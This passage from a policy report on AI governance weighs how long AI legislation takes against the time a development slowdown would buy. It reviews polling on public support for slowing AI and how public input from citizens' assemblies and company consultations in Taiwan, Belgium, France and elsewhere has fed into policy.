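Disclosure laws may also make later triggers more likely, because legislators can hear about incidents that companies must report. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a study from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative research group, finds incident reporting in the laws of all three states that have regulated frontier models, Illinois being the third. How well this works will depend on officials who are still working out the details. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, argues a year after SB 53 passed that California's choices in carrying out the law will matter for AI governance around the world. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a co-author, helped lead the expert group whose advice Newsom had sought.

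### How much time is left over

We can now replace the invented process time in the earlier example of a legislature and a dangerous capability with a real one from the EU's record. The spare time is the number of months from the trigger to the danger, minus the process time. If it is negative, the law is late.

As an illustration, suppose a striking new model alarms legislators today, a seriously dangerous capability will arrive in 24 months at the present pace, and legislators need 39 months, the time the EU took from proposal to entry into force.

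| What happens | Trigger to danger | Process time | Spare time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 24 | 39 | −15 |
| AI advances at half speed after the trigger | 48 | 39 | +9 |
| 12-month pause after the trigger | 36 | 39 | −3 |
| 12-month pause just before the trigger, and nobody starts work | 24 | 39 | −15 |
| 12-month pause just before the trigger, and work starts on its first day | 36 | 39 | −3 |

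Without a slowdown, the law is 15 months late. Halving the pace stretches the whole 24 months to 48, so the law is 9 months early. A 12-month pause after the trigger leaves it 3 months late. The same pause before the trigger gains no time if legislators spend it waiting, as in the earlier example. If they start work when the pause begins, they gain the full 12 months. The 36 months in the last row run from the start of that work.

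The law in this example would be ready on time only if a pause after the trigger lasted 15 months, or if AI advanced at about 62% of its present speed (24 divided by 39) until the law was ready. Both go far beyond what the companies propose. With the two months that Lifland expects from Amodei's waiting period, the law would still be about 13 months late.

Changing the process time has just as much effect. If the process took 22 months, as in New York, the law would be in force 2 months early without any slowdown. If it took 12 months, as in California, the law would be a year early. If it took 45 months, as the EU did to reach its first applicable rules, the law would be 21 months late, or 9 months late with the 12-month pause. Cutting 15 months from the process would help the timetable as much as a 15-month pause, and would not need China's agreement.

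But those short process times were for disclosure laws, and nobody has shown that a legislature can write a workable licensing system in a year. Haste also harms deliberation. Congress passed the Patriot Act, which greatly widened police and surveillance powers, within 45 days of the attacks of 11 September 2001, and members had very little time to read it. A country that always waits for a triggering event and then hurries will pass laws in time, but with hardly any public debate.

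The calculation also assumes that somebody knows when the danger will arrive, and nobody does. If it is equally likely to arrive at any time between 12 and 60 months after the trigger, a law that takes 39 months has about a 44% chance of being in time. A 12-month pause after the trigger raises this to 69%. Each month gained adds about two percentage points, so even a short slowdown helps, provided that legislators are already at work.

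### International deadlines

In November 2026, several leaders tried to set global deadlines for governing AI. UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). The EU spent more than three times as long on its AI Act, even though its members already share a parliament and a court.

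Such speed has a precedent, at least for a modest treaty. The nuclear reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government said nothing for two days while the fallout crossed borders. Five months later, states adopted a convention that obliges them to notify one another of such accidents, and it entered into force a month after that. They could act this quickly because the International Atomic Energy Agency had existed for almost thirty years and had already drawn up guidelines. AI has no such agency, and no AI accident has frightened every government at once.

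The closest equivalent is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on 9 November 2026. They promise to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadline and no common limits on risk, and the US, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The EU's standards bodies had public deadlines, so everyone could see when they missed them.

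Britain will hold the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and wants to use it for a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced the plan on 30 November and will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. A summit gives negotiators a deadline because leaders dislike leaving without an agreement, but that also makes them more willing to sign a vague one.

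Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, which a parliamentary committee had asked for in September. Waiting for the compact before drafting the bill would delay British rules. If the compact takes until the end of 2027 and the bill then needs 20 months, as South Korea's did, the rules would apply from about August 2029. At the same pace, a bill started in January 2027 could be in force by September 2028. Officials could draft it during the negotiations and adjust it afterwards, much as the EU added a chapter on general-purpose models to a bill it was already considering.

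## What polls in favour of slowing AI show

Campaigners for a slowdown say the public has already made up its mind, and can cite the majorities in the 2026 polls Hendrix collected. If they are right, extra time would mainly help voters overcome opposition. But the public debate has yet to happen if respondents were only giving a first opinion.

### Majorities since 2023

In August 2023, the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that wants AI regulated, published an early and much-quoted result in *Poll shows overwhelming concern about risks from AI*. In the survey, by the polling company YouGov, 83% of voters thought AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* describes a survey from the same year, by a research project on attitudes to AI, that asked people about the present pace of AI instead of what should happen next.

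The Future of Life Institute commissioned a poll to accompany its October 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence, and summarised it in *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). YouGov (2026) ran a later poll for *The Economist* in May. The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, ran another just after Amodei called for a slowdown, and published the results in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC, 2026). The AP-NORC poll is the strongest of the five because its respondents came from a panel that NORC recruits at random, while most online pollsters rely on volunteers.

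| When | Pollster (sponsor) | Sample | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | YouGov (AIPI) | 1,001 voters | Slow AI down or speed it up? | 72% slow down, 8% speed up |
| 2023 | *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* | US adults | Is the pace too fast, fine or too slow? | 49% too fast, 30% fine, 2.5% too slow |
| Sept–Oct 2025 | Bryson Gillette (Future of Life Institute) | 2,000 adults | Should anyone develop superhuman AI? | 30% never, 34% only once shown to be safe |
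| May 2026 | YouGov (*The Economist*) | US adults | Is AI advancing too fast or too slowly? | 71% too fast, 2% too slowly |
| Sept 2026 | AP-NORC | 2,140 adults | Too fast, about right or too slow? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |

The rows do not form a trend because the questions differ, but two pollsters have each repeated a question over time. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that the share of adults who thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI was 69% in April 2025 and 74% in March 2026. Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited or more concerned. The share who were more concerned rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023, the year after ChatGPT appeared, and was still 50% in 2025.

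Some measures are less steady. Gallup's yearly survey with Bentley University found that attitudes to AI improved for two years, then cooled in 2026, most of all among young adults (Gallup, 2026). The share who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 73% to 79%. So concern about AI can ease as people get used to it and later return.

In the AP-NORC poll, majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) thought AI development was too fast.

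Evidence from other countries is thinner and more mixed. In a January 2025 YouGov poll for ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, 87% of British adults wanted a law making developers prove a system safe before release, and 60% wanted to outlaw AI smarter than humans. But when Pew surveyed 25 countries that spring, only 34% of adults in the median country were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with half in the United States and 16% in South Korea. Ipsos found in 2024 that 83% of Chinese respondents expected more benefits than drawbacks from products that use AI, compared with 39% of Americans. Its online samples in China over-represent people in cities, and people there may be careful about what they tell a pollster. Even so, American opinion alone cannot support a slowdown that China would have to join.

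### How the question changes the answer

In 2023 AIPI's pollster in effect asked people to choose between slower and faster. Public First, a polling firm unconnected with the political group of the same name, also let people choose about the same pace. According to AI Impacts, a research group that collected surveys from that year, 33% chose slower, 39% the same pace and 11% faster. Many people who choose slower over faster when those are the only options evidently don't object to the current pace. Different firms ran the two polls, so the middle option may not explain the whole gap, but it probably explains much of it.

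Poll results also depend on whether people hear the other side. Data for Progress, a progressive polling group, gave people one message in favour of slowing AI and another against it, and 56% agreed with the first and 35% with the second. That 35% is four times the share that AIPI found for speeding up AI. Ipsos asked people to choose the bigger risk, "unchecked development of AI" or government regulation that slows it down, and 75% chose unchecked development, but the word "unchecked" makes that option sound worse. AIPI has also used one-sided wording. One question in its *AI Toplines* (2026), a June poll of 1,007 likely voters, sets out the supporters' case before asking for a view.

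Simply mentioning competition with China in a poll question persuades few people to reject a slower approach, although American opponents of a slowdown use this argument most. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll in which 8 in 10 registered voters preferred a careful approach that manages the risks, and 2 in 10 preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. In a 2025 survey that Gallup ran with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group concerned with America's technological rivalry with China, 80% wanted to keep rules for safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly.

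But neither pollster told people that China might take the lead if America slowed down, as opponents predict. Public support is also much less clear for the kind of international agreement that a serious slowdown would probably need. In May 2026 Fox News asked 1,002 registered voters whether the United States should coordinate AI regulation with other countries. 51% said yes and 49% preferred to act independently, with 6 in 10 Democrats favouring coordination and 6 in 10 Republicans favouring independence.

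Polls also suggest that the public expects medical benefits from AI but still wants more rules. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 57% of Americans in early 2026 expected AI to improve medical research, and 65% said the government had done too little about AI. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 45% thought AI in science would make life better for the average person and 35% thought it would make life worse, yet 70% expected unintended harm. These views are compatible. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) summarized its September poll as showing that people want to slow AI but not stop it. A harder question is whether people would accept a slowdown that delayed new cancer treatments by three years.

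The Future of Life Institute's 64% also combines two groups. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports them separately, and discloses that the institute donates to Transformer's publisher. The 30% who said "never" want a permanent ban. The 34% who said "only once shown to be safe" would let development go ahead after tests they trusted, but they might disagree widely about which tests to trust. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, went further and said that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence", as quoted by Fortune (2025). He subtracted the 5% who supported the status quo of unregulated development, but the remaining 95% need not share any view about a race.

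Supporters of a slowdown may hope for different things from it. In the AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 adults thought it very or extremely important that the government protect workers, about as many as wanted it to keep AI under human control. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) includes an interview with a truck driver in rural Minnesota who pictures driverless trucks running on the motorway day and night. A pause would do little for him, because it would leave existing AI in use. He and Amodei could both tell a pollster that AI is moving too fast and still want completely different laws.

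### Last on the list

Salience is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues. A voter may think AI is moving too fast and still choose a candidate because of the price of petrol. In *Most Important Problem*, Gallup asks Americans every month to name the country's most important problem in their own words. The category for advances in computers and technology got 1% or less in every month from April to September 2026, a period that includes the Hugging Face incident.

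AI's political importance has grown since 2023, from almost nothing. The main national exit poll in the 2024 presidential election offered voters five issues, none of which was AI. By the midterm elections of November 2026, candidates were arguing about AI and pollsters had added it to their lists of issues. Mills (2026) reports in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* that AI came last on the list used by Cygnal, a Republican polling firm, with 1% saying it had driven their vote. In the Associated Press's survey of voters, about 4 in 10 named the economy as the top issue and 3 in 10 named the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters' top issues* (2026).

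As a rough calculation, suppose 1% of voters choose on AI alone, and that they divide like the AP-NORC respondents who thought the pace was wrong, with 64 saying it was too fast for every 8 saying it was too slow. A candidate who promises to slow AI would gain about 0.9% of the vote and lose 0.1%. That lead of 0.8 points would decide only the closest races, and the candidate would have to weigh it against any hostile advertising and lost donations the promise brought.

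AI is a low priority for the public outside America too. Gallup's *The World’s Most Important Problem* (2026), which covered 107 countries and areas, found that people's top concerns were the economy, work, governance and safety.

On the same day in November, however, voters sided against the development of data centres (the large buildings full of computers that run AI) in 40 of 41 local ballots. They passed 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have helped builders. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, saw little difference between Democrats and Republicans in the areas that passed such measures.

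The two results are consistent because a ballot measure puts a single issue to voters. Someone who ranks AI twentieth among the country's problems still votes yes or no on it, and the majority decides. In a congressional election, the same voter chooses between two candidates with positions on every issue, and AI has little effect on that choice. The United States has no national referendum, so federal AI law depends on elections in which it matters how important voters consider an issue.

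The ballots are weaker evidence about frontier AI, because people objected to higher electricity bills and water use as well as to AI, and because opponents are more likely to force a vote where they expect to win. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic candidates, warned against treating the results as a national mandate. He said voters were angry because "they felt like the world was spinning faster" and they had less and less control. He noticed that the Republican governor of Texas and the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania had both grown more sceptical of data centres as election day approached. Politicians apparently react to an issue that almost nobody ranks first if they think an opponent could use it against them.

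### Majorities without laws

Policies with large majority support often fail to become law. In 2013 around 9 in 10 Americans supported background checks on all gun buyers. The Senate voted 54 to 46 for a narrower bill, which failed because it needed 60 votes. People who opposed the bill were more likely to choose a candidate based on guns alone than people who supported it, and senators knew this.

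With AI, the organised opposition is a well-funded industry, but it has split. Two networks of super PACs (committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with the candidates) spent heavily in 2026. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, describes them:

- Leading the Future wants light regulation and one national set of rules that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who run a venture capital firm, gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife are among the other large donors.
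- Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant support from Anthropic. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, adds that Amodei gave $1 million himself, and that the company gave millions to an associated nonprofit on condition that it did not spend the money on elections.

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 seats in Congress. They spent the most on a Democratic House primary in New York, where Leading the Future spent $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Opponents of regulation may have helped defeat its best-known sponsor in New York, but the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety, and Bores thinks the spending drew attention to the issue.

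After that the industry became cautious. A few days before the vote, only 5% of the groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to Sledge's analysis of election filings. Leading the Future put most of its later money into safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million for a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline". In October Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Most Republicans whom either network backed in close races lost. Because they include candidates backed by the group that wants more regulation, the party's poor results that night probably explain the losses better than the candidates' views on AI.

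The AI groups' spending may have deterred legislators from proposing bills before anyone voted, an effect that election results would not show. Leading the Future copied its method from the cryptocurrency industry, which built up a large fund in 2024 and used it to punish candidates who favoured strict rules. In *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (2026), Stan describes the AI groups' aims as blocking state rules and punishing the lawmakers who push them. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), Leading the Future sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, which a watchdog says breaks disclosure rules. This may make it hard for voters to see who is paying.

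Supporters of regulation also lack a party that the public clearly trusts more on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on the issue, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. Matt Levendusky, a political scientist who works with the Annenberg centre, thinks whichever party convinces people that it has the right approach stands to benefit. So far neither party has had to convince them, because voters with the same complaint are spread across both.

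### An ignored will or a first opinion

There is a good case that the public has already decided. Since 2023, pollsters with different sponsors, samples and questions have almost always found that far more Americans want AI slowed down than sped up. This held before and after the alarming incidents of 2026, and among supporters of both parties. Even when Data for Progress gave people an argument against slowing AI, only 35% agreed with it. Most voters' opinions on taxes and defence are no better informed, and nobody tells legislators to ignore those. On this reading, the remaining problem is one of power, and a slowdown would help by leaving time for at least one more election, perhaps with AI a higher priority for voters.

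Doubters can answer that respondents give up nothing by agreeing with a pollster. In a 1970s experiment, researchers in Cincinnati asked people about the "Public Affairs Act of 1975", which did not exist, and about a third gave an opinion. Most questions about slowing AI leave "slowing" nearly as undefined as that act, so respondents don't learn whether they are supporting a 60-day waiting period or a ban for a generation. Their view of the technology may also be out of date, since 43% told YouGov in mid-2026 that AI was worse than humans at thinking and reasoning, and only 17% that it was better. The share who want a slowdown can be 72% or 33% in the same year, depending on the answer options.

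The American pollster Daniel Yankelovich offered a way to decide between such readings in *Coming to Public Judgment* (1991). He thought an opinion had matured when it was stable, when it did not contradict the person's other opinions, and when the person accepted its consequences. Opinion on AI is fairly stable, at least in the totals. It is less consistent, since far more people want AI slowed than want to coordinate with other countries. There is very little evidence on whether people accept the consequences, because pollsters have seldom told them what they might lose in a slowdown.

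That makes the polls much better evidence of what the public does not want than of what it wants. A politician can be fairly sure that voters would not welcome faster development and would accept safety rules and more supervision, but could not learn from any of these polls how long a pause should last, who should end it, or whether it should go ahead without China. The argument that legislators must wait for a public debate is therefore weak for compulsory testing and much stronger for an open-ended ban.

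### Surveys that could tell

Better surveys could narrow the disagreement within months, and for far less than the New York primary cost.

Interviewing the same people twice would show whether they have a real opinion. Suppose 640 people in a panel of 1,000 say in March that AI is moving too fast, and 640 say so again in September. If each person in effect answered at random, with a 64% chance of choosing "too fast", only about 410 would say it both times (0.64 × 0.64). If nearly all 640 were the same people both times, they would have a real opinion. Polls that draw a new sample each time, as Quinnipiac's do, cannot distinguish these cases.

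A poll could also test whether people still support slowing AI when told about a downside. A pollster would ask a random half of the sample whether the United States should slow AI, and the other half whether it should do so even if China took the lead for two years. Because the split is random, the difference between the halves would measure the effect of mentioning China's lead. Other groups could be asked about delayed medicines, lower share prices or inspections of private computing centres. If support for a slowdown fell from 70% to 60%, politicians would have a robust majority. If it fell to 35%, the original 70% would be a poor guide to whether the public would accept that downside.

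To measure salience, researchers can instead show people pairs of invented candidates whose positions on AI, taxes, abortion and health care vary at random, and ask which one they would vote for. Over many pairs, this shows how much support a candidate gains or loses by wanting to slow AI when everything else is equal. This measures salience better than asking people to rank issues, because they may care about an issue they would never rank first.

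The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation usually briefs its respondents on a proposal and shows them arguments for and against it before asking for their judgement. In its survey of 1,202 adults in the summer of 2025, majorities in both parties supported an international treaty against lethal autonomous weapons. Its director, Steven Kull, concluded that Americans are wary of government regulation but warier of unconstrained AI. The program's respondents read the arguments alone, though, and never have to defend an answer to someone who disagrees, as members of a citizens' assembly do.

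## What citizens' assemblies on AI have produced

The members of a citizens' assembly are chosen by lot. They hear experts, argue for several days and have to persuade one another to agree on recommendations. A deliberative poll is shorter and produces survey results. Researchers survey a random sample, brief its members, let them discuss the issue in small groups and then ask the same questions again.

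Governments, companies and universities have tried both methods on AI. The evidence is limited, but it gives some idea of how long deliberation takes, whether it changes minds and whether anybody acts on the result.

### One afternoon in Taiwan

Taiwan's case looks the most encouraging, because a law followed within four months. On 23 March 2024 the Ministry of Digital Affairs, which Tang then led, ran an online deliberative poll with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab and a Taiwanese university. The ministry sent 200,000 text messages, received 1,760 usable replies and balanced its selection by gender, age and region. Seven experts advised on the reading material at a meeting in early February. The 447 participants held discussions in two sessions in one afternoon, put questions to a panel of experts and took the survey again.

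Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs reported how many participants agreed with each statement after its *"Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity" Citizens' Deliberative Assembly*, and how much that figure had changed. The "before" figures here are calculated from those two numbers.

| Statement | Agreed before | Agreed after |
|---|---|---|
| AI has a positive effect on my daily life | 67% | 77% |
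| AI has a negative effect on my daily life | 16% | 35% |
| Government should heavily fine platforms that misuse AI | 90% | 86% |
| Government should suspend AI systems that break information standards until they are fixed | 90% | 84% |
| Platforms must disclose the algorithms they use on content | 83% | 56% |

Participants came away seeing both more good and more harm in AI, as one would hope from a decent discussion. Support for most rules started very high and fell slightly. The last row is the most useful. A poll would have found that five in six Taiwanese wanted platforms to disclose their algorithms, and a legislator might have relied on that figure, but support fell to little more than half after one afternoon of argument.

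Tang has since described the event as an assembly on scam advertisements. In Tang's account, more than 85% of the participants were happy with a bundle of policies, "so, it became law". The order of events in 2024 suggests the participants had a smaller part in the law. They discussed information integrity, meaning how far people can trust what they see online, and none of their four questions was about scam advertising as such. The government had had an anti-fraud strategy since July 2022, according to Taiwan's Ministry of Justice. Two weeks before the poll, Tang told reporters that legislators should quickly amend the electronic signature law to make impersonation harder, and told a committee that Tang's ministry would take over regulating large advertising platforms (Taipei Times, 2024). The ministry's first statement on the results, *The moda hosts online citizens' deliberative assembly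 for utilizing AI*, called them a reference for AI policy and did not mention an advertising law.

On 17 April Tang presented the participants' conclusions to Meta, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, in the same week that the ministry gained its new authority over advertising platforms. In reply, Meta's and Google's representatives mostly described labels and detection tools that the companies already had or were planning (*Meeting with international AI companies on information integrity alignment assembly*). On 9 May the Cabinet approved an anti-fraud bill that required foreign platforms to appoint a legal representative in Taiwan and set fines of up to NT$25 million (about US$770,000) for ignoring an order to take down a scam advertisement (Chin, *Cabinet approves bills targeting scams*). The legislature passed the bill on 12 July (Chung, 2024).

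The law did not originate with the participants. They may have strengthened Tang's position with the companies and the legislature, but an ordinary poll could have done some of that, since 92% wanted labels on AI-generated content before the discussions began.

Tang also says that impersonation scam advertisements, one category of fraud, fell by more than 94% within a year of the law taking effect. Digital Watch's *Taiwan targets Facebook scam ads with new penalties* cites a magazine's estimate that Taiwanese people were losing NT$400 million a day to scams of all kinds, 70% of it connected with Facebook. The two figures may cover different periods, but a minister was still planning penalties against Meta after Tang had left office.

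### Three weekends in Brussels

Belgium's foreign ministry convened a citizens' panel on AI for the country's presidency of the Council of the EU in the first half of 2024. It sent 16,200 letters to random addresses, received 1,170 positive replies and drew 60 people by lot, with extra places for young people. They met on three weekends, in February, March and April. Each received €320, plus childcare and a hotel room if needed, and only three dropped out.

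The members began with demonstrations of 15 uses of AI and chose their own themes. They produced nine messages, including that AI should help workers without replacing them, that monopolies in AI threaten democracy, and that doctors and soldiers must remain responsible for decisions made with the help of a machine. They also asked for follow-up, saying they had done their part and expected decision-makers to do theirs.

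The report that Belgium's presidency published in 2024, *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU*, gives members' average answers, on a five-point scale, to the same questionnaire at the start and end. Trust in AI rose from 2.6 to 3.8, and worry about its development fell from 3.5 to 2.8. Agreement that AI threatens employment fell from 2.9 to 1.5, close to the lowest possible score, although members warned in their text of lost pay, unemployment and the threat to many professions. They may have come to think these dangers manageable. Trust in the EU institutions hardly changed, but members became more confident that citizens drawn by lot can handle complex questions.

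Petit and Oleart (2026), who sat in on the sessions, offer a less flattering explanation of the gain in trust. In *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy*, they report that the organisers thought members were too critical of AI after the early sessions and changed the choice of speakers for the last weekend to "re-balance" their view. More than 40 experts took part, mostly from universities, consultancies and business. Petit and Oleart saw no trade unions or critical groups working on data rights. They also describe a moderator cutting off a member who asked why the session on defence had ignored Israel's use of AI in Gaza.

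Even with perfect organisers, the panel would have come too late to influence its obvious target, the AI Act. EU negotiators agreed on the Act in December 2023, and the European Parliament approved it in March 2024, between the panel's first and second weekends. According to a notice published by Press Club Brussels, the Act did not sufficiently cover some of the members' main concerns, such as deepfakes and AI's effect on the environment. In 2026, two years after the panel's warning, European legislators tightened the Act on one kind of deepfake, but they did so because of the Grok scandal.

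The foreign ministry had promised that the citizens' vision would "inspire" the European Commission and the Belgian government and "inform their policies" (Belgium's FPS Foreign Affairs). Officials responded at a ceremony in May, five weeks after the last session. Nobody had committed to answering each message, and the organisers had deliberately asked for a broad vision instead of recommendations.

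### Did the discussion change their minds?

In both Taiwan and Belgium, the published results compare participants only with their own earlier answers, so something other than the deliberation may have changed their views. For instance, the passage of the AI Act was in the news during the eight weeks of Belgium's panel, and it might have reassured even people who did not take part.

The standard remedy is a control group, a similar sample that answers both surveys but doesn't deliberate. Suppose support for a rule rises from 60% to 70% among participants and from 60% to 66% in the control group. Participants' support would probably have risen six points without the discussion, which accounts for the other four. This method is called difference in differences.

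Stanford researchers used it in the largest exercises on AI, which Meta paid for and calls Community Forums. After a pilot on climate misinformation, Meta brought together more than 6,000 people in 32 countries to discuss bullying in virtual reality. It announced a forum on generative AI in June 2023 and held it that October, with 1,545 people from scientific samples in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States (Stanford CDDRL's *Navigating the Future of AI*). They considered what principles should guide how a chatbot deals with its users. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's report (2024) gives participants' ratings of each proposal before and after the discussions, alongside the control group's ratings.

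Majorities in all four countries thought AI had had a positive effect. They accepted chatbots that sound human or draw on past conversations, as long as users know. Meta's representative told Tang's April meeting that participants were excited about AI but worried about misinformation, human rights, privacy and the sources chatbots draw on. Most of this is easy for a company to accept. Participants could shape how a chatbot behaves, but Meta did not ask them whether it should build more powerful ones, or how fast.

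A second forum on AI, in October 2024, covered agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Participants discussed how far an agent should act on its own initiative and how people and agents should interact, according to Stanford CDDRL's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025). In 2025 Stanford opened the format to several companies at once, including Meta, Oracle, PayPal and the AI developer Cohere. A company that slows its agent down with extra confirmations may lose customers to one that doesn't, so companies might find it easier to adopt such a safeguard if the public asks all of them for it.

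Meta published the results of each of its two AI forums about six months after the forum. A Meta representative told Democracy Technologies that the company was still working out how best to bring the forums' input into its system, but that "the commitment is very real". A company with that commitment could say in advance which product decisions a forum will affect, and report afterwards what it did with each recommendation.

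### What Anthropic and OpenAI did with public input

Anthropic's 2023 experiment went further in one respect, because it used the public's answers to train a model. Working with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that develops ways for the public to shape technology, the company recruited about 1,000 Americans who were roughly representative of the adult population. On Polis, a website where people write short statements and vote on one another's, they contributed more than 1,100 statements and cast about 38,000 votes. The researchers turned the popular statements into a constitution, a list of principles for training a model. It overlapped by about half with the one Anthropic's staff had written, and put more weight on impartiality and on access for people with disabilities.

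They then trained two small models that differed only in their constitutions. The two were about equally capable, and people rated them about equally helpful and harmless. The model with the publicly sourced constitution showed less bias on a standard test of social stereotypes. This is good evidence that ordinary people can write usable instructions for an AI. But the process wasn't deliberation as this report uses the word, because participants could vote on a statement but not reply to it or hear the reasons for it.

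Anthropic took one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, into the constitution of its Claude 3 models in March 2024. It wrote its next constitution, in January 2026, without a comparable public process. In the meantime, as Landemore recounts, it had used an AI model to interview nearly 81,000 users in 159 countries in a single week about how they use AI and what they hope for. Such interviews are evidently now quick and cheap to run, but Anthropic has not tied the answers to a decision.

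In 2023, OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI programme gave $100,000 to each of ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, to build ways of consulting the public. The teams tried video discussions, AI-written summaries of group opinion and maps of people's values, and OpenAI published their results in January 2024. Landemore, who advised the programme, complains that nothing of the same reach followed, though OpenAI did run a modest follow-up in August 2025. It compared the judgements of about 1,000 people around the world with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, and changed some passages where the two disagreed. OpenAI chose both the questions and which disagreements to act on.

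### The French test

No assembly on AI has had a strong promise that its proposals would be acted on, so the best evidence of how much such a promise achieves comes from climate policy. In April 2019, after months of protests that began over a fuel tax, President Emmanuel Macron announced a Citizens' Convention on Climate. Its organisers chose 150 people by lot and asked them how France could cut its greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from their 1990 level by 2030, in a spirit of social justice. Macron said he would send their proposals "without filter" to a referendum, to parliament or straight into regulation.

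The members of France's Citizens' Convention on Climate met for seven long weekends between October 2019 and June 2020 and produced 149 proposals, which lawyers helped them draft. Eight days after the final vote, Macron accepted all but three: a 4% levy on large dividends, a lower speed limit on motorways and a change to the preamble of the constitution. The main law based on the proposals took effect in August 2021.

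Estimates of how much of the Convention's work survived differ. The government said it had carried out about 100 of the 146 accepted proposals, wholly or in part. The environmental news site Reporterre found in the spring of 2021 that about 10% had come through intact, 37% in weaker form and 53% not at all. The members met again in February 2021 and rated the government's response 3.3 out of 10 on average.

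One proposal illustrates much of the gap. The members wanted to end domestic flights by 2025 wherever a low-carbon alternative took under four hours. Parliament set the limit at two and a half hours by train, which in practice ended three routes from one Paris airport. A minister can count the proposal as done, a critic can count it as weakened, and a member of the Convention may feel that it no longer achieves its purpose. By Reporterre's figures, the success rate is 10% if only intact proposals count and 47% if weaker versions count too. The government's figure of two-thirds is higher because it also includes measures that officials regarded as under way, some of which they had already planned, and leaves the three refusals out of the total.

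A fairer count would fix the categories before the government replies, score each proposal by the emissions it would save, and exclude measures that would have happened anyway. The result would probably be closer to Reporterre's, because legislators weakened several of the most ambitious measures, including compulsory home renovation. Still, parliament restricted flights, banned some fossil fuel advertising and made it illegal to rent out the worst-insulated homes, which is more than most consultations achieve.

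Ireland's assembly on abortion had very different uptake from the French assembly on climate. In 2016 and 2017, 99 citizens and a judge spent five weekends on Ireland's near-total abortion ban and voted to replace it. A parliamentary committee took up their report, and in May 2018 66% of voters agreed to remove the ban from the constitution. The referendum came about 13 months after the assembly's vote, nearly the same as the 14 months between the French assembly's vote and the climate law. In Ireland, a single question went to a committee whose job was to consider it, and then to the voters. In France, ministries and parliament worked through 149 proposals while the affected industries lobbied them, and only the president had made a promise.

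Ireland's assembly was the easier case because public opinion had been moving for years and a yes-or-no question is hard to weaken. A licensing law for frontier AI would be much more like the French package.

### Weeks of talk, months of waiting

| Exercise | Preparation | Deliberation | What came next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan, information integrity | About 6 weeks from the experts' meeting | 1 afternoon | Talks with companies after 25 days, fraud law after 16 weeks |
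| Belgium, AI | 12 weeks | 3 weekends over 8 weeks | Officials' reactions after 5 weeks |
| Meta, chatbots | 4 months from the announcement | October 2023 | Published results after 6 months |
| France, climate | 5 months from the announcement | 7 weekends over 9 months | Law after 14 months |
| Ireland, abortion | 3 months | 5 weekends over 5 months | Referendum after 13 months |

The Belgian preparation time runs from the start of the organisers' project in December 2023 (Missions Publiques' *Citizen Panel on Artificial Intelligence*).

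Preparing a citizens' assembly takes longer than the deliberation itself. The Belgian panel met for six days, which could fit into a single week if members were able to take the time off. Organizers also have to write to thousands of households, find speakers and check the briefing material, but they could do most of this in advance. A state that kept a recruitment system, trained staff and a tested online platform ready could probably hold a national deliberation within a few weeks of deciding to.

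Lifland estimates that Amodei's proposed waiting period would gain about two months. That is long enough for an exercise like Taiwan's, from the first experts' meeting to the final survey, but too short for Belgium's, which took 20 weeks, and far too short for France's. A slowdown of a year or two would leave room for all three.

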